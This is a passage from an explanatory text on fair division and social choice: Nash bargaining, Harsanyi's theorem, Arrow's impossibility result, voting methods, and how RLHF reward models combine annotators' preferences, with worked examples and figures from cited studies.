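Each u is one person's gain. When α is 0, W is the plain sum. When α is 1, W is the logarithm of the product, so it ranks outcomes exactly as the Nash product does. As α grows without limit, the choice approaches maximin. If Ben has half of Ana's gain, an extra unit for him counts 2^α times as much as an extra unit for her. That is the same under the sum, twice as much under the product, and four times as much when α is 2. If we treat Ana's and Ben's units as comparable, the family gives these points on their line:

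| α | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | 120 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 68.6 | 38.6 |
| 1 (product) | 60 | 45 |
| 2 | 55.7 | 48.2 |
| No limit (maximin) | 51.4 | 51.4 |

Maximin gives the same result as the egalitarian rule here, but the two can differ. When Ben's machine broke and he could get at most 45, the egalitarian rule limited Ana to 45 too. The usual version of maximin maximizes the smallest gain, then the second-smallest, so she gets 60.

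For the three groups, the equal proposal, (51, 51, 51), becomes the choice when α reaches about 0.47. Someone can therefore prefer it without accepting the product rule, let alone maximin.

The product is the only rule in the family that doesn't require measuring Ana's and Ben's utilities in a common unit. Multiplying Ben's utilities by k multiplies his term in W by k^(1−α), which changes the balance between him and Ana unless α is 1.

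### Harsanyi's argument for adding

In 1955 Harsanyi published a theorem that seems to settle the matter in favour of the sum. It has three premises:

1. Each person ranks gambles by their average (expected) utility, as in Nash's theory.
2. The group, or whoever chooses for it, also ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility of its own.
3. If every person is indifferent between two prospects, so is the group.

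Everyone also agrees on the probabilities. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant. If the group must also favour any prospect that somebody prefers and nobody opposes, all the weights are positive.

On Ana and Ben's line, for example, a fair coin toss between (40, 60) and (120, 0) gives them expected gains of 80 and 30. Both are indifferent between the toss and the schedule (80, 30), so by the third premise the group is too. By the second premise, the toss is worth to the group the average of its two outcomes' values, so the schedule (80, 30) must also be worth that average. The same reasoning applies to any two points and any odds, so the group's utility must change at a constant rate as each person's utility changes, and only a weighted sum does that.

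The Nash product fails this test. The product is 2,400 at (40, 60) and 0 at (120, 0), for an average of 1,200, but it is 2,400 at their midpoint, (80, 30). Anyone who uses the product as the group's utility has to give up one of the premises.

### Is a coin toss fairer than a gift?

The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise in 1967. Suppose Ana and Ben both want an indivisible prize, and a mediator thinks it would be equally good for either to have it. The second premise then implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving the prize to Ana. Most people would say the toss is better, because it gives Ben a chance.

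One could reply that "Ana wins a fair toss" and "Ana gets the prize through favouritism" are different outcomes, which the group can value differently, but this works only if Ana or Ben cares about the procedure. If they care only about who ends up with the prize, each is indifferent between the two outcomes, and under the third premise the group must be indifferent too.

A better defence concerns what happens after the toss. Suppose the coin lands in Ana's favour. The mediator could now give her the prize or toss again. If tossing is always better than giving the prize outright, the mediator should toss again, and so on forever. Diamond's supporters can answer that Ben has already had his chance, so a second toss would add nothing. This seems right, but it means that whether a choice is fair depends on what came before it as well as on the prospects still open.

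### What the utilities measure

The numbers in the theorem represent choices between gambles. The economist Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, objected that none of the premises makes these numbers a measure of how well off people are. Suppose well-being has its own scale, on which the two proposals give people (1, 101, 101) and (51, 51, 51). Suppose also that everyone is cautious, so that each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. The utilities then add up to about 21.1 for the unequal proposal and 21.4 for the equal one.

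So the sum of utilities can favour the outcome with less total well-being. In this case, summing utilities is the same as applying the family's rule with an α of 0.5 to well-being. Someone can therefore accept all of Harsanyi's premises and still reject utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being. A utilitarian can answer that choices between gambles are our best evidence of how much a change improves someone's life. That may be true, but it is a further premise that the theorem doesn't support.

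The theorem also does not specify the weights, and on Ana and Ben's line a small change in them can move the choice from one end to the other.

One convention for setting weights gives every party's utilities the same range over the available options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe a weakness in it. They study what to do when you are unsure which moral theory is true, and they treat the theories as the parties. In one example, a grant-maker is torn between a theory that counts all sentient animals and a theory that counts only humans:

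| Application | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Without the rat experiments, both theories have a range of 10 points, and eradicating the disease has the largest total, 24. Including the experiments widens the first theory's range to 70 points, so each of its points counts a seventh as much as before. The cash programme then wins, even though nobody would fund the experiments. Measuring ranges over only the efficient options would avoid this and make the convention more stable, but parties with equal ranges may still have different amounts at stake.

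### When the parties disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes shared probabilities. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asks what an efficient policy looks like when people's probabilities differ. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values the whole cake at 30, half of it at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. They could tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each would then expect 27, more than the 20 they would get from half.

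A robot that maximises a sum with fixed weights can't carry out this plan. If Alice's share of the weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot halves the cake whatever colour it sees. Outside that range, it gives the whole cake to the same person every time.

Critch proved that an efficient policy must estimate each party's gain using that party's own beliefs, and must multiply each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what the machine later observes. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice thought a red image nine times as likely as Bob did. If the machine sees a red image, the ratio of their weights becomes nine to one, so Alice gets the cake. When the parties share the same beliefs, their relative weights never change, and the policy maximises Harsanyi's weighted sum.

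The proof uses an imaginary coin. Heads means that Alice's beliefs are true and her utilities are the ones to maximise, and tails means the same for Bob. The starting weights are the probabilities of heads and tails. A policy is efficient exactly when it is the best policy, for some such coin, for someone who can't see how the coin landed. That person would revise the probabilities as evidence came in, and the revised probabilities are the shifting weights.

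The plan is efficient only by Alice's and Bob's own estimates. Whatever the real chance of a red image, it gives them a total of 30, while halving the cake gives them 40. At least one of them is badly wrong about the sensors, and a mediator who knew more could reasonably advise against the bet. Predicting well doesn't make anyone's interests more important, so the only justification for the shift in weights is that both parties agreed to it in advance. Efficiency also doesn't determine the starting weights, because, as Critch notes, a policy that serves only one party is efficient too.

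### What everyone could accept

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Contractualism*, the term can mean any view that bases morality on agreement, or only the view of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Scanlon asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject. On a common reading, we compare people's complaints one at a time and reject the principle that leaves someone with the largest complaint.

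This method blocks some results that the sum allows. Suppose a policy would save a thousand people 1 dollar each and cost one person 500 dollars. Adding the gains and losses favors the policy, even though that person's complaint is far larger than anyone else's. But the method that blocks it would also protect one person from losing 500 dollars even if a thousand others then had to lose 499 each.

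Comparing the three groups' complaints does not clearly favour either proposal. The first group gets 50 dollars less under the unequal proposal, and each of the others gets 50 dollars less under the equal one. A contractualist who favours (51, 51, 51) has to argue that the first group's complaint is stronger because that group would otherwise get only 1 dollar.

Another approach is to ask what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which person they will be. Harsanyi gave the chooser an equal chance of being anyone. The unequal proposal then has an expected gain of 67.7, compared with 51 for the equal one, so the chooser picks the proposal with the larger total gain. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls assumed that the chooser doesn't know the probabilities either. He argued that because the choice is binding and the worst position might be intolerable, the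 chooser should make the worst position as good as possible.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that maximin is an absurd guide to risk. It would require a New Yorker with a dull job to turn down a much better one in Chicago because the plane there might crash. Maximin also ranks (2, 2, 2) above (1, 101, 101). Rawls had said that his principle was for a society's basic institutions, not for abstract cases like this one, and that it compares goods, such as income and opportunities, instead of utilities. These limits make the principle more plausible, but they also mean that it doesn't tell a mediator how to divide a clinic's budget.

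Rawls is right that not knowing the odds differs from knowing that they are equal. But Harsanyi can treat equal odds as a way of giving everyone's interests the same weight, so the chooser doesn't need to believe the odds are equal. Rawls's better argument against adding is that it ignores the separateness of persons. A person who loses a gamble at least chose to take it, whereas the group that gets 1 dollar never agreed to risk anything.

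Experiments haven't resolved the dispute. Bruner and Lindauer report in *The varieties of impartiality, or, would an egalitarian endorse the veil?* that the exact circumstances of the choice strongly affect which arrangements people endorse. The design of the veil of ignorance therefore needs its own justification.

### Imagined bargains

Real negotiation among everyone affected is usually too slow. Levine, Chater and colleagues propose in *Resource-rational contractualism* that people make moral judgments by approximating the agreement such a negotiation would reach. Sometimes people imagine the bargain, and sometimes they follow a rule to save effort. The paper shows how agreement can differ from adding gains with an example of ten tokens, each worth 1 dollar to one person and 2 dollars to another. Maximizing the sum of their gains gives all ten tokens to the second person, which the first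 would never accept. Maximizing the Nash product, in which the gains are multiplied, gives them five each, although this lowers the total from 20 dollars to 15.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same approach for AI systems. In its formula, a system picks the reasoning method with the largest expected Nash product minus a penalty for the resources the method uses. This subtraction brings back the problem of units. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten makes the product ten times larger but leaves the penalty unchanged, so an arbitrary choice of scale can determine how much reasoning the system should do.

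Researchers tested four language models on 240 cases, such as whether to open an unreachable colleague's protected file. In half the cases, breaking the rule would benefit everyone, and in the rest it would bring a small benefit to the rule-breaker alone. Models that followed rules wrote little but did badly when breaking the rule would help everyone. Models that imagined a negotiation were almost always right but wrote the most, and models that first chose between the two methods fell in between. However, the researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched what a bargain would recommend, so the scores show that the models can apply the method but don't show whether its answers are right.

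Bargaining also gives less to people with weak fallbacks. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that some people have almost no bargaining power, yet many of us think they have basic rights. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar argue in *The missing moral content in contractarian models* that judging such unequal relations requires standards of fairness beyond self-interest. Lloyd points out in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that animals and people not yet born can't bargain at all.

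Imagining a bargain also has a practical weakness. In *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, Mullen and Bauman cite research on how people's self-centred views limit their ability to simulate negotiations. Even if people use shortcuts, the shortcuts need not aim at agreement. In *What is Morality for?*, Lieder, Cheung and Maier argue that people can combine limited mental effort with other moral theories, as they can with contractualism.

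### Settling questions one at a time

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise a more technical objection to multiplying. Their case involves two moral theories, but the same numbers could describe Ana and Ben deciding whether to open on Sundays and whether to buy a kiln. Ana slightly prefers to open, and Ben strongly objects. Ana badly wants the kiln, and Ben is slightly against it. Their utilities, with Ana's first, are:

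| | Open on Sundays | Stay closed |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the kiln | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Don't buy it | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Ana and Ben settle each question separately, and each person's fallback is the answer that is worse for them, Nash's rule selects a coin toss both times. The four outcomes are then equally likely, and both expect 0. If they settle the questions together, with −10 as each person's fallback, the rule selects buying the kiln and staying closed, which gives each of them 9. Adding their gains selects that package either way, because buying the kiln leaves Ana 19 better off and Ben 1 worse off, while staying closed leaves Ben 19 better off and Ana 1 worse off.

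A mediator can avoid the worst of this by bundling the issues, but it is hard to decide which issues to include, because the bundle could also cover next year's disputes. Adding the gains avoids the problem whenever the issues are independent, but only if the mediator can compare Ana's units with Ben's.

Nash's rule also treats chance oddly. If each party's utility rises in proportion to the money it gets, the rule ranks tossing a coin for the whole sum above giving it all to one party, as Diamond does, but level with splitting it equally. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that donors who like to split their budget between two causes would be just as happy to toss a coin. This objection is weaker when the parties are people than when they are moral theories. If someone would rather have 50 dollars for certain than a coin toss for 100, their utilities already reflect this, and the rule then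 ranks the split higher.

### Which compromise do people prefer?

Moore and colleagues asked people in the United States to advise a health department on which of three proposals was the "best compromise" between three equal groups. The gains were cheaper visits, shorter waits, shorter journeys or extra years of life. In the example of (1, 101, 101) and (51, 51, 51), the third proposal was (51, 1, 1), which gives the first group the same gain as (51, 51, 51) and the other two groups less.

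The main test used 18 scenarios in which the sum and the product favoured different proposals. Such scenarios are rare when every gain is 1, 51 or 101, making up 162 of 19,657, but they rise to about 17% when gains can be any whole number from 1 to 101. Some respondents saw only the numbers. Others saw a bar chart, in which the largest sum covers the largest area, or a three-dimensional chart, in which the largest product fills the largest box, or both. Each condition produced 216 answers:

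| Respondents saw | Chose the product's favourite | Chose the sum's favourite | Chose the third proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 54% | 17% | 29% |
| Bar chart | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| 3D chart | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| Both charts | 73% | 11% | 16% |

The product won easily in every condition, even with the bar chart, which draws attention to the sum. The result is less reliable for respondents who saw only numbers, because many of them seem to have struggled with the task. When the same proposal had both the highest sum and the highest product, only 42% of them chose it, compared with 64% to 76% of those who saw charts.

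Moore and colleagues also tried a sum with a penalty for inequality. At two of the penalty levels they tested, it led to the same choice as the product in every scenario, so these answers don't show that people multiply gains rather than add them with such a penalty. Where the product and maximin led to different choices, respondents preferred the product, which suggests that most people want some protection for the worst-off group, but not regardless of how much others lose.

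The researchers gave the same task to language models of the time, with written calculations in place of the charts. GPT-4 chose the proposal with the largest product of gains in 83% to 93% of its answers, depending on the condition, and never chose the one with the largest sum. Claude 3 Opus chose the proposal with the largest product in 86% to 94%. But when the same proposal had both the largest product and the largest sum, GPT-4 chose it only 40% to 65% of the time, so it can't have been multiplying consistently. GPT-3.5 chose the proposal with the largest product less reliably, and the older davinci-002 did no better than guessing.

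People may judge the product differently when asked a different question. In *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, Malter and Metcalfe asked people whether the Nash outcome was moral in two scenarios. More than 80% called it immoral in one scenario, and a plurality did in the other. The two studies are compatible, because people can regard a deal as a sensible compromise and still think it is wrong.

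Surveys like these are a useful check on theorists, who often rely on their own intuitions about a few chosen cases. A rule that most people reject in a simple case needs a good argument. But a majority can share a bias, and adding a chart raised support for one answer from 54% to 76%, which makes it hard to treat that answer as a settled view about fairness. The surveys may be more useful for predicting which proposals people will accept, though the respondents were outsiders who gave up nothing by recommending (51, 51, 51). In a real dispute, two of the three groups would each have to give up 50 dollars for it.

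## What can be decided from rankings alone?

The people in those surveys could see exactly how much each group would gain. A mediator often knows less, because it is easier to say which of two options you prefer than to put a number on the difference. Suppose three tenants must agree on one use for a spare room, and the mediator has only their rankings:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
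| Ida | gym | library | playroom |
| Jon | library | playroom | gym |
| Kim | playroom | gym | library |

Two of the three tenants prefer the gym to the library, two prefer the library to the playroom, and two prefer the playroom to the gym. Whichever use the mediator proposes, there is another that two of them prefer. The Marquis de Condorcet described such majority cycles in 1785.

A cycle also gives power to whoever sets the order of voting. If the tenants first choose between the gym and the library, the gym wins and then loses to the playroom. If they start with the library and the playroom, the gym wins in the end. If they start with the playroom and the gym, the library wins.

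### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions for a rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking:

1. Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
2. Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
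3. Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
4. Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose strict preferences the group always shares, whatever the others want.
5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.

With three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions. The last condition shares its name with one of Nash's axioms, but Nash's axiom is about removing options, while Arrow's condition is about changes in how people rank them.

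Geanakoplos (2005), in *Three brief proofs of Arrow’s Impossibility Theorem*, shortened the proof by looking for a voter who can single-handedly move an option from the bottom of the group's ranking to the top. In outline, for any rule that meets the other four conditions:

1. Suppose every tenant puts the library either first or last. The group must then do the same. If it instead ranked the gym at least as high as the library, and the library at least as high as the playroom, we could have every tenant put the playroom above the gym without changing how anyone ranks either of them against the library. By independence, the group would still rank the gym at least as high as the playroom, although everyone now prefers the playroom.
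2. Start with the library last on every list, and move it to first place for one tenant at a time. The group has it last at the start and first at the end, and by step 1 it is never in between. So it jumps from last to first when one particular tenant moves it. Say this is Jon.
3. Now let Jon rank the gym first, the library second and the playroom third. Tenants who moved the library before him keep it first, the rest keep it last, and all of them rank the gym and the playroom however they like. Everyone ranks the gym against the library as they did just before Jon's move, so the group prefers the gym. Everyone ranks the library against the playroom as they did just after his move, so the group prefers the library. The group therefore prefers the gym to the playroom because Jon does, whatever the others think.

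Repeating the argument with a different option moved in step 2 shows that someone has the same control over each remaining pair. That person must also be Jon, because his original move in step 2 changed how the group ranked the library against both other options. Jon therefore controls every pair, which makes him a dictator.

Independence is the easiest condition to doubt. Arrow argued that if a candidate dies, voters' opinions of that candidate shouldn't affect the choice among the survivors. The political scientist Gerry Mackie objected that the condition also excludes voters' opinions of options that are still available. In the American election of 2000, it makes sense to compare Bush with Gore without asking what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln, but the condition also requires ignoring what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot.

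Independence also prevents a group from favouring envy-free divisions. Suppose Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. To find out whether either envies the other, we need to know how each ranks this division against the one with the baskets swapped. Under independence, the group can't use that information when it compares this division with any division other than the swapped one.

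In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) draw the usual lesson that a rule based on rankings must either let the way people rank other options affect how it compares two options, or accept dictators, oligarchies or vetoes.

### Ways round the theorem

One way is to stop requiring the rule to handle every combination of rankings. Suppose the tenants are choosing a closing time of 9, 10 or 11 o'clock. Each has a favourite, and likes other times less the further they are from it in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when preferences are single-peaked like this and the number of voters is odd, comparing options in pairs by majority vote always produces a ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top. If there are three tenants and their favourites are 9, 10 and 11, then 10 beats each of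 the other times by two votes to one.

If rankings of three options are single-peaked, nobody ranks the middle option last. Each use of the spare room is some tenant's last choice, so no ordering of the uses makes the tenants' rankings single-peaked. Discussion might make them single-peaked. If the tenants came to see the question as one about noise, they could order the uses from quiet to loud and still disagree about how much noise is right. The encyclopedia cites evidence from 2013 that deliberation sometimes moves preferences in this direction, though a mediator can't count on it.

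Another way is to choose by lottery. A maximal lottery sets each option's chance of winning so that, if we draw one option from it and one from any other lottery, the expected number of people who prefer the first is at least as large as the expected number who prefer the second. If one option beats every other by majority, it gets all the probability. For Ida, Jon and Kim, each use gets a chance of one third. A lottery avoids breaking the cycle at an arbitrary point, but two of the tenants will still want to overturn the result once they know it.

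Knowing how strongly each person feels can also help, but Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility result still holds unless we can compare strength of feeling between people. The Nash product needs no such comparison, but it measures all gains from the disagreement point. Its ranking of two schedules therefore depends on a third outcome, which violates Arrow's independence condition.

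Grades require less than utilities do. Suppose the tenants grade the three uses like this:

| | Gym | Library | Playroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | excellent | good | poor |
| Jon | poor | excellent | acceptable |
| Kim | acceptable | poor | excellent |
| **Median** | acceptable | good | acceptable |

The rankings are the same as before, but the library now wins. With an odd number of people, ranking options by their median grade meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. However, this works only if everyone means much the same thing by "good". If people differ widely in how generously they grade, the grades contain no more usable information than the rankings, and a result similar to Arrow's impossibility theorem applies again.

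### When a majority and the Borda count disagree

The Borda count, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, gives an option points for its place in each ranking. With three options, a first place is worth 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. Suppose three of a building's five tenants rank the gym first, the library second and the playroom third. The other two rank the library first, the playroom second and the gym third.

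The gym beats each of the other uses by three votes to two, but the library has the most Borda points, with 7 to the gym's 6 and the playroom's 2. If the two library supporters swapped their second and third choices, the gym would win by 8 points to 7, even though everyone would still rank the gym and the library in the same order. So the Borda count violates independence. It also gives the library supporters a reason to put the gym last even if they prefer it to the playroom. A later section discusses this problem.

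Which use is the better compromise depends on facts that the rankings leave out. Here are two sets of utilities that fit them, on a scale that we assume is the same for everyone:

| | Gym | Library | Playroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: each of the three | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Case 1: each of the two | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| **Case 1: total** | 30 | 47 | 10 |
| Case 2: each of the three | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Case 2: each of the two | 8 | 10 | 9 |
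| **Case 2: total** | 46 | 23 | 18 |

In the first case, choosing the library barely hurts the majority and spares two people an outcome they hate. In the second, the minority would hardly mind the gym.

The Borda count in effect treats every step down a ranking as equally large. This is a fair guess when the options are varied and nobody chose them to influence the result. In that case, someone who ranks the gym below even the playroom probably dislikes it quite a lot. The guess is especially useful when the group will make only one decision and everyone must live with it. Majority comparison is safer when an interested party wrote the list, or when only two of the options are serious. It also suits a group that votes often on matters of similar weight, because people who lose one vote can expect to win others.

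*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes a standard complaint that the Borda count can reward bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

### Near-duplicates and the Schulze method

Suppose the third option, instead of a playroom, is a second plan for the library with fewer shelves. Everyone ranks it just below the first plan, so the five rankings have the same pattern as before, and the original library plan still beats the gym by 7 to 6 in the Borda count. Without the second plan, the gym would win by 3 points to 2. The library's supporters can therefore change the result in their favor by adding a worse version of their own proposal.

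Near-duplicate options can also hurt each other's chances. If the tenants name only their favourites, two similar library plans may split the library's support and let the gym win with a minority of the votes.

The Schulze method avoids both problems. Conitzer and colleagues have an example that helps to show how it works, with 23 voters and three options:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
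| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 7, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The Borda count picks C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant run-off, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first-place votes, picks A.

The Schulze method, as *Split Cycle* (2020) defines it, compares options by chains of majority wins, where a chain is as strong as its smallest margin. B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7, so the chain from B to A has strength 3. A beats B directly by only 1, so B ranks above A. B's direct win over C has strength 3, while the chain from C to B through A has strength 1, so B also ranks above C and wins. A maximal lottery would also favour B, with a 7 in 11 chance, but would give A a 3 in 11 chance and C a 1 in 11 chance.

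If one option beats every other by majority, the Schulze method picks it. In *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018), Markus Schulze proves that moving an option up a voter's ranking never hurts that option. *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* (2024) describes the method as one of very few that combine this property with protection against near-duplicates. In the example with two library plans, the gym wins whether or not the second plan is on the list.

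The protection is hard for voters to see, though. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) shows that instant run-off and a related method, ranked pairs, can proceed in rounds that make it obvious that adding duplicates is futile, while the Schulze method can't. The Schulze method also uses only majority margins, so it picks the gym in both cases in the table of utilities, including the one where two people hate the gym.

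### Training a language model as a vote

Developers of language models have to combine the preferences of far more people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human annotators compare pairs of answers from a model. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by scoring each answer, and the developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Each answer gets only one score even when annotators disagree, so the training has to settle the disagreement. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that alignment is a social choice problem whenever people's utilities are linear in an answer's features.

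The usual reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula. If two answers have scores r and s, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^(s − r)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%.

Halpern and colleagues describe an older result about training that scores answers from comparisons. If there are unlimited comparisons, every pair comes up equally often, and each answer can have any score, then the scores rank the answers by their real average win rates, which is the Borda ranking. Training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted average win rate equals its real one, since otherwise changing that answer's score slightly would improve the fit. If we count an answer as tying with itself, all the answers face the same competitors, so a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, and therefore a higher real one.

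We can check this by treating the five tenants as annotators and the gym, library and playroom as answers. The gym wins 60% of its comparisons, the library 70% and the playroom 20%, which matches their 6, 7 and 2 Borda points. If we fix the gym's score at 0, the best fit gives the library about 0.31 and the playroom about −1.24. These scores imply that 58% of people prefer the library to the gym, but only 40% do.

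Many developers first replace the votes on each pair of answers with the majority's choice, treating the minority as noise. Halpern and colleagues explain that the reward model then ranks answers by how many other answers they beat, which puts the gym first. Cleaning the data this way can therefore determine which answer wins.

Intensity gets lost as well. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that in a linear version of the model, RLHF weights each person by how unpredictable their choices are. Someone who picks each answer half the time gets a weight of 0.25 on that pair, and someone who picks one answer 90% of the time gets 0.09. People with clear preferences therefore have less influence on the result than a plain average would give them.

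### Where real training departs from the ideal

Near-duplicates are a bigger problem for language models than for tenants, because a model can phrase one answer in hundreds of ways. Like the Borda count, the standard method can produce scores that depend on how many versions of an answer are in the data. Halpern and colleagues describe a 2025 fix that gives less weight to answers with many similar answers around them. Developers would still have to decide when two answers count as similar.

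A real reward model also can't give every answer its own independent score, because it must score answers that nobody has compared. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats written principles as the voters, so one voter might prefer the more helpful answer and another the less toxic one. It proves that, because of this constraint, an answer that is better on every principle can still receive a lower score, which violates even the Pareto condition.

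A reward model can rank two options the wrong way round even when all the voters agree on them, if the options differ in some minor respect. This happens because disagreement limits how far apart the scores can move, and training uses that limited room where it reduces the total error most, on comparisons that are common or involve large differences. More flexible reward models can also fail this way. Hollender and Kraiczy construct failures for polynomials of any fixed degree and for simple neural networks of any fixed width. For linear models, they recover the guarantee that unanimous preferences are respected, but only with idealised data in which the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths. Their failures are specially built cases, so they don't show how often this happens in practice.

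### Distortion

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility a method can lose because it uses only comparisons. The measure, called distortion, is the best average utility that any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy that the method produces, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 means that the method always achieves the best possible average, and a distortion of 2 means that in the worst case users could have been twice as well off on average. The definition assumes that everyone's utilities lie on a common scale from 0 to 1, so it relies on interpersonal comparisons of utility.

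They also assume that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with that person's utilities multiplied by a number β in place of the scores. A larger β means people choose the answer they prefer more reliably. Suppose β is 5 and one answer has utility 1 for a fifth of users and 0 for the rest. Every other answer has utility 0 for that fifth and 0.1 for everyone else. The minority picks the first answer over any other more than 99% of the time, but the majority, with less at stake, picks against it only 62% of the time. The first answer therefore wins almost exactly half its comparisons, as do all the others.

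With one comparison per person, no method can find the special answer in such data, although its average utility is 0.2 and the others' is only 0.08. Gölz and colleagues prove that in the worst case every such method has a distortion of at least

k = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 when β is 5 and close to β/2 when β is large.

They compare three training methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and in their analysis it is equivalent to RLHF. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no rival policy beats on average, which makes it a version of the maximal lottery. Its name refers to Nash's idea of equilibrium in games and has nothing to do with the Nash product. Developers usually also keep the trained model close to the original one, which changes the bounds:

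| Method | No limit on change | Must stay close to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At most k², and at least about β when β is large | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | k | k |

So Nash learning has the smallest distortion that one comparison per person allows. The exponential figure for RLHF comes from a case with three answers. Most people like the first answer best, but the original model almost never gives it, and training can't move the model far enough to change that. The second answer is slightly useful to most people, and the third is useful only to a tiny minority. Nearly all the comparisons in the data are against the first answer, and the third does slightly better than the second in these comparisons because its few supporters feel strongly. The third therefore gets a higher score, and the trained model gives most people an answer that is of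 no use to them.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace this failure to a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the original model gives. They prove that when the two match, RLHF with a cap on extreme rewards has distortion of order β, the best possible up to a constant factor. So which answers annotators are shown may matter more than the choice between RLHF and Nash learning.

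### Guarantees for groups

A good average can hide a bad result for some users. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) presents a method that gives different answers to users in different groups. The groups can overlap, so one person might be both a parent and a coffee expert. With one comparison per user and enough users in each group, the method brings every group's distortion down to about k at the same time. A group's distortion approaches 1 if nearly all its members share a favourite answer and the model is free to give it.

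The researchers tested the new method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. Distortion for the worst-off of six groups averaged 1.08 with the new method and 1.28 with Nash learning, which learned one policy for everyone. Serving the coffees at random gave 1.12, so Nash learning did worse than random choice by this measure. It had raised average welfare at the expense of several groups. The test was exploratory, and the researchers chose the groups partly by judgement after seeing some of the data.

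### What a mediator can do about it

The group method works because it can give a coffee expert and a parent different answers. Ana and Ben must share one workshop schedule, so the method doesn't help a mediator who has to propose one.

If a mediator is built on a model trained in these ways, its first draft will tend towards what a broad range of annotators, all strangers to the dispute, found acceptable. That may be a sensible compromise, but it may also be bland wording that doesn't resolve the dispute. The training data contain no information about how much Ana cares about Saturdays.

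Unlike a reward model, a mediator can ask people further questions. Halpern and colleagues explain why even a little more information is valuable. If each person makes only one comparison, a population that is indifferent between two options looks the same as one that is bitterly split, because the answers divide evenly in both cases. With two comparisons per person and some mild assumptions, we can work out how the different kinds of preference are distributed, then apply whichever rule we like to combine them.

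Rankings alone settle very little between two parties. Whenever Ana and Ben disagree about a pair of schedules, the vote is tied one to one, so majority comparison can only remove inefficient schedules. This is still worth doing, because a model's own scores might favour a schedule that both would reject. To choose among the remaining schedules, the mediator needs to know how much Ana and Ben each stand to gain.

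In larger groups, a mediator can put drafts to a vote, but it usually writes those drafts itself. If it offers four versions of one settlement and one version of another, a Borda count can favour the first settlement just because it has more versions. The Schulze method, which an AI mediator described in a later section uses to choose between drafts, prevents this if everyone ranks the four versions next to each other, but it doesn't help if all the drafts are versions of the same settlement.

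## Whose preferences should count, and which of them?

Bargaining rules and voting rules both start from a fixed list of people. In the fishing venture the list was Eva, Finn and Gita. Hugo, whose guesthouse loses $20,000 a season to the noise of their boat, was not on it. Suppose the noise wakes his guests only when the boat leaves at four in the morning. Leaving at seven would cost him nothing but would cut the crew's earnings from 90 to 80, again in thousands of dollars:

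| | Crew | Hugo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at four | 90 | −20 | 70 |
| Leave at seven | 80 | 0 | 80 |

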